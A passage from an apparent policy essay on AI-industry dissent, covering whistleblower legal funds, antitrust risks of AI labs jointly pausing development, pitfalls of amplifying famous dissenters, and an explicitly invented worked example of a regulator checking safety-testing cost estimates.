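A legal defense fund pays a dissenter's lawyers, which matters most in private arbitration, where a former employee may face a large company alone. Frances Haugen had help from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid when she took her documents to the SEC and Congress. A fund can't easily replace what a dissenter gives up. With $5 million, it could pay for 25 cases at $200,000 each, but could replace the lost shares of only two people who each gave up $2 million, as Daniel Kokotajlo was nearly forced to do. A fund's donors can also be used to discredit a dissenter. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, had helped finance Whistleblower Aid, and Facebook's defenders used this to suggest that Haugen was part of a campaign. A fund that publishes its donors and doesn't let them choose cases can answer that charge more easily.

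Investors can share the burden and exposure of dissent by acting together. In 1971 the Episcopal Church asked General Motors shareholders to vote for the company to leave South Africa because of apartheid. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister who had just joined the board, spoke for the proposal against his fellow directors. It won barely 1% of the vote, but religious investors went on to form a lasting coalition. Sullivan wrote a code of fair employment for American companies in South Africa in 1977, and Congress included a similar code in the sanctions law it passed over President Reagan's veto in 1986. A year later Sullivan concluded that his code had failed to end apartheid and told companies to leave. The episode is an encouraging example of what a lone director can start, though the campaign outside boardrooms was far bigger.

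Investor coalitions now face legal risks as well. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that they had used their holdings in competing coal companies to reduce output. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

### When competitors agree to slow down

The same law applies more directly to AI companies that want to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead thinks a joint pause in developing AI models could look like a limit on output.

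The legal risk of a pause depends on its design, according to Felstead. If each lab decides alone to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge, but competitors may carry on. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test models and trigger pauses. This is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. The features that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

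Companies can't count on safety as an antitrust defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient toward an AI pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

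On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies formed an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly supported Dario Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that paying customers will get less for their money. They also cite the July employees' letter. Plaintiffs can therefore use dissent that other executives endorse as evidence against all of them.

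The plaintiffs accept that companies may slow down individually or ask the government for rules. Courts have protected joint lobbying since a 1961 Supreme Court case in which railroads had campaigned against truckers, partly through groups that looked independent. Competitors can therefore jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down, and obeying such a law wouldn't be a conspiracy.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said as a personal opinion that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing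 of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Andreessen Horowitz had already taken the strict view in April, telling regulators in *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) that competitors' exchanges of output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". That view suits an investor in start-ups, since start-ups would have little part in talks between the leading labs, but it is also the traditional legal position.

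The United States has no general federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The uncertainty may already limit safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. An article in Lawfare suggests this limit may reflect fear of regulators.

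Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The Chamber, a trade association, chose the experts, though it says they come from across the political spectrum. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department plans to challenge an arrangement. The letters often take months, according to Just Security, but ProMarket reports that the department issued several quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of a federal case, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Guidance seems reasonable for sharing test results and incident reports. For a slowdown,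 a law would be safer for the companies and would let elected officials set the terms.

### How amplification goes wrong

**A dissenter's fame can be mistaken for evidence.** Journalists and committee staff repeatedly call the few famous dissenters they know, but a co-founder may know less about a particular test than the engineer who ran it. Committees can ask all witnesses what they saw firsthand, then invite that engineer or request the records. A warning with few details, like the one AI insiders published in 2024, is a reason to investigate but should not be treated as a finding.

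Wealthy insiders can also crowd out everybody else. A former executive can afford to spend months in Washington, but a warehouse worker or someone who lives beside a data center can't. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, yet the best-known AI hearings have been about the worries of researchers and executives. Official channels can make this worse. In Europe, people without a professional connection to an AI provider must identify themselves to use a separate complaints tool, according to the European Commission. Legislatures could hold hearings in the places affected, pay witnesses' travel costs and reserve places for workers and residents. Regulators could give everyone the anonymity they offer insiders.

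Companies can stage support or dissent. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that broadband companies had funded a campaign that sent federal regulators more than 8.5 million comments in favor of ending "net neutrality" rules, mostly in the names of people who hadn't consented. A company could just as easily pay for a group of "concerned founders" who ask for a weak rule in place of a strong one. Disclosing who funds a group and checking its members' identities makes this harder, but a group of real people with real opinions can still owe its prominence to a sponsor.

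Publicity can also bring retaliation. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October think their treatment will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. Whistleblower protections help in some cases, but a committee can often prevent retaliation by taking evidence in private and asking the company for the records, so that nobody knows who suggested the request.

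These safeguards partly conflict. Anonymity protects employees from retaliation, but it also makes staged dissent easier. A good compromise is for an independent body to know who the dissenters are and who pays them, and to publish the payments but not the names.

### Checking a former executive's claim

The invented dispute over the cost of safety testing can show how these checks work together. As before, the industry, now represented by a trade association, estimates $5 million a year for each developer, and an insider estimates $200,000. This time the insider is a former executive of a large developer and writes to a regulator that wants outside testers to examine every frontier model for dangerous abilities.

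The regulator first asks what the executive would gain from the rule. The executive still owns shares in the developer, which has already built a secure testing facility, and advises a company that sells tests. Both companies would benefit from the rule, so the regulator should check whether $200,000 would be enough for a company without its own secure testing facility.

The executive remembers a memo with the estimate, but handing it over might break a confidentiality agreement. The regulator therefore asks the developer directly for its testing budgets, and asks two smaller developers and the association for theirs. The $200,000 turns out to cover only the testers' fee. Each test also takes $250,000 of engineers' time and $50,000 of computing, so the full cost is $500,000. The association reached $5 million by assuming that developers would have to repeat the whole test for each of ten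 minor updates a year.

Budgets show what companies expect to spend, so the regulator also needs an independent test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist. Here the regulator pays two evaluators with no stake in the outcome to run the proposed test on a large developer's model and on a start-up's. They also run it on a model with a known dangerous ability to check that the test detects it. It does, and the evaluators confirm the estimated cost of $500,000. But the start-up also has to spend $600,000 once to set up a secure facility.

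| Developer | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with $10 billion in revenue and its own facility | $500,000 (0.005% of revenue) | $500,000 (0.005%) |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue | $1.1 million (2.2%) | $500,000 (1%) |

Finally, the regulator publishes both original claims, the executive's interests, the cost calculations and the test method, leaving out trade secrets. It invites comments before relying on any of this material. A start-up that releases three new models a year might object to testing each one. The regulator could pay for a shared test facility and require a full test only for major new models.

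The executive's figure was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the association's was too high by a factor of ten. The regulator and the legislature must still decide whether the rule is worth $500,000 a year, and the executive has no special authority on that question. But without the executive's letter, the regulator might never have questioned the association's $5 million estimate.
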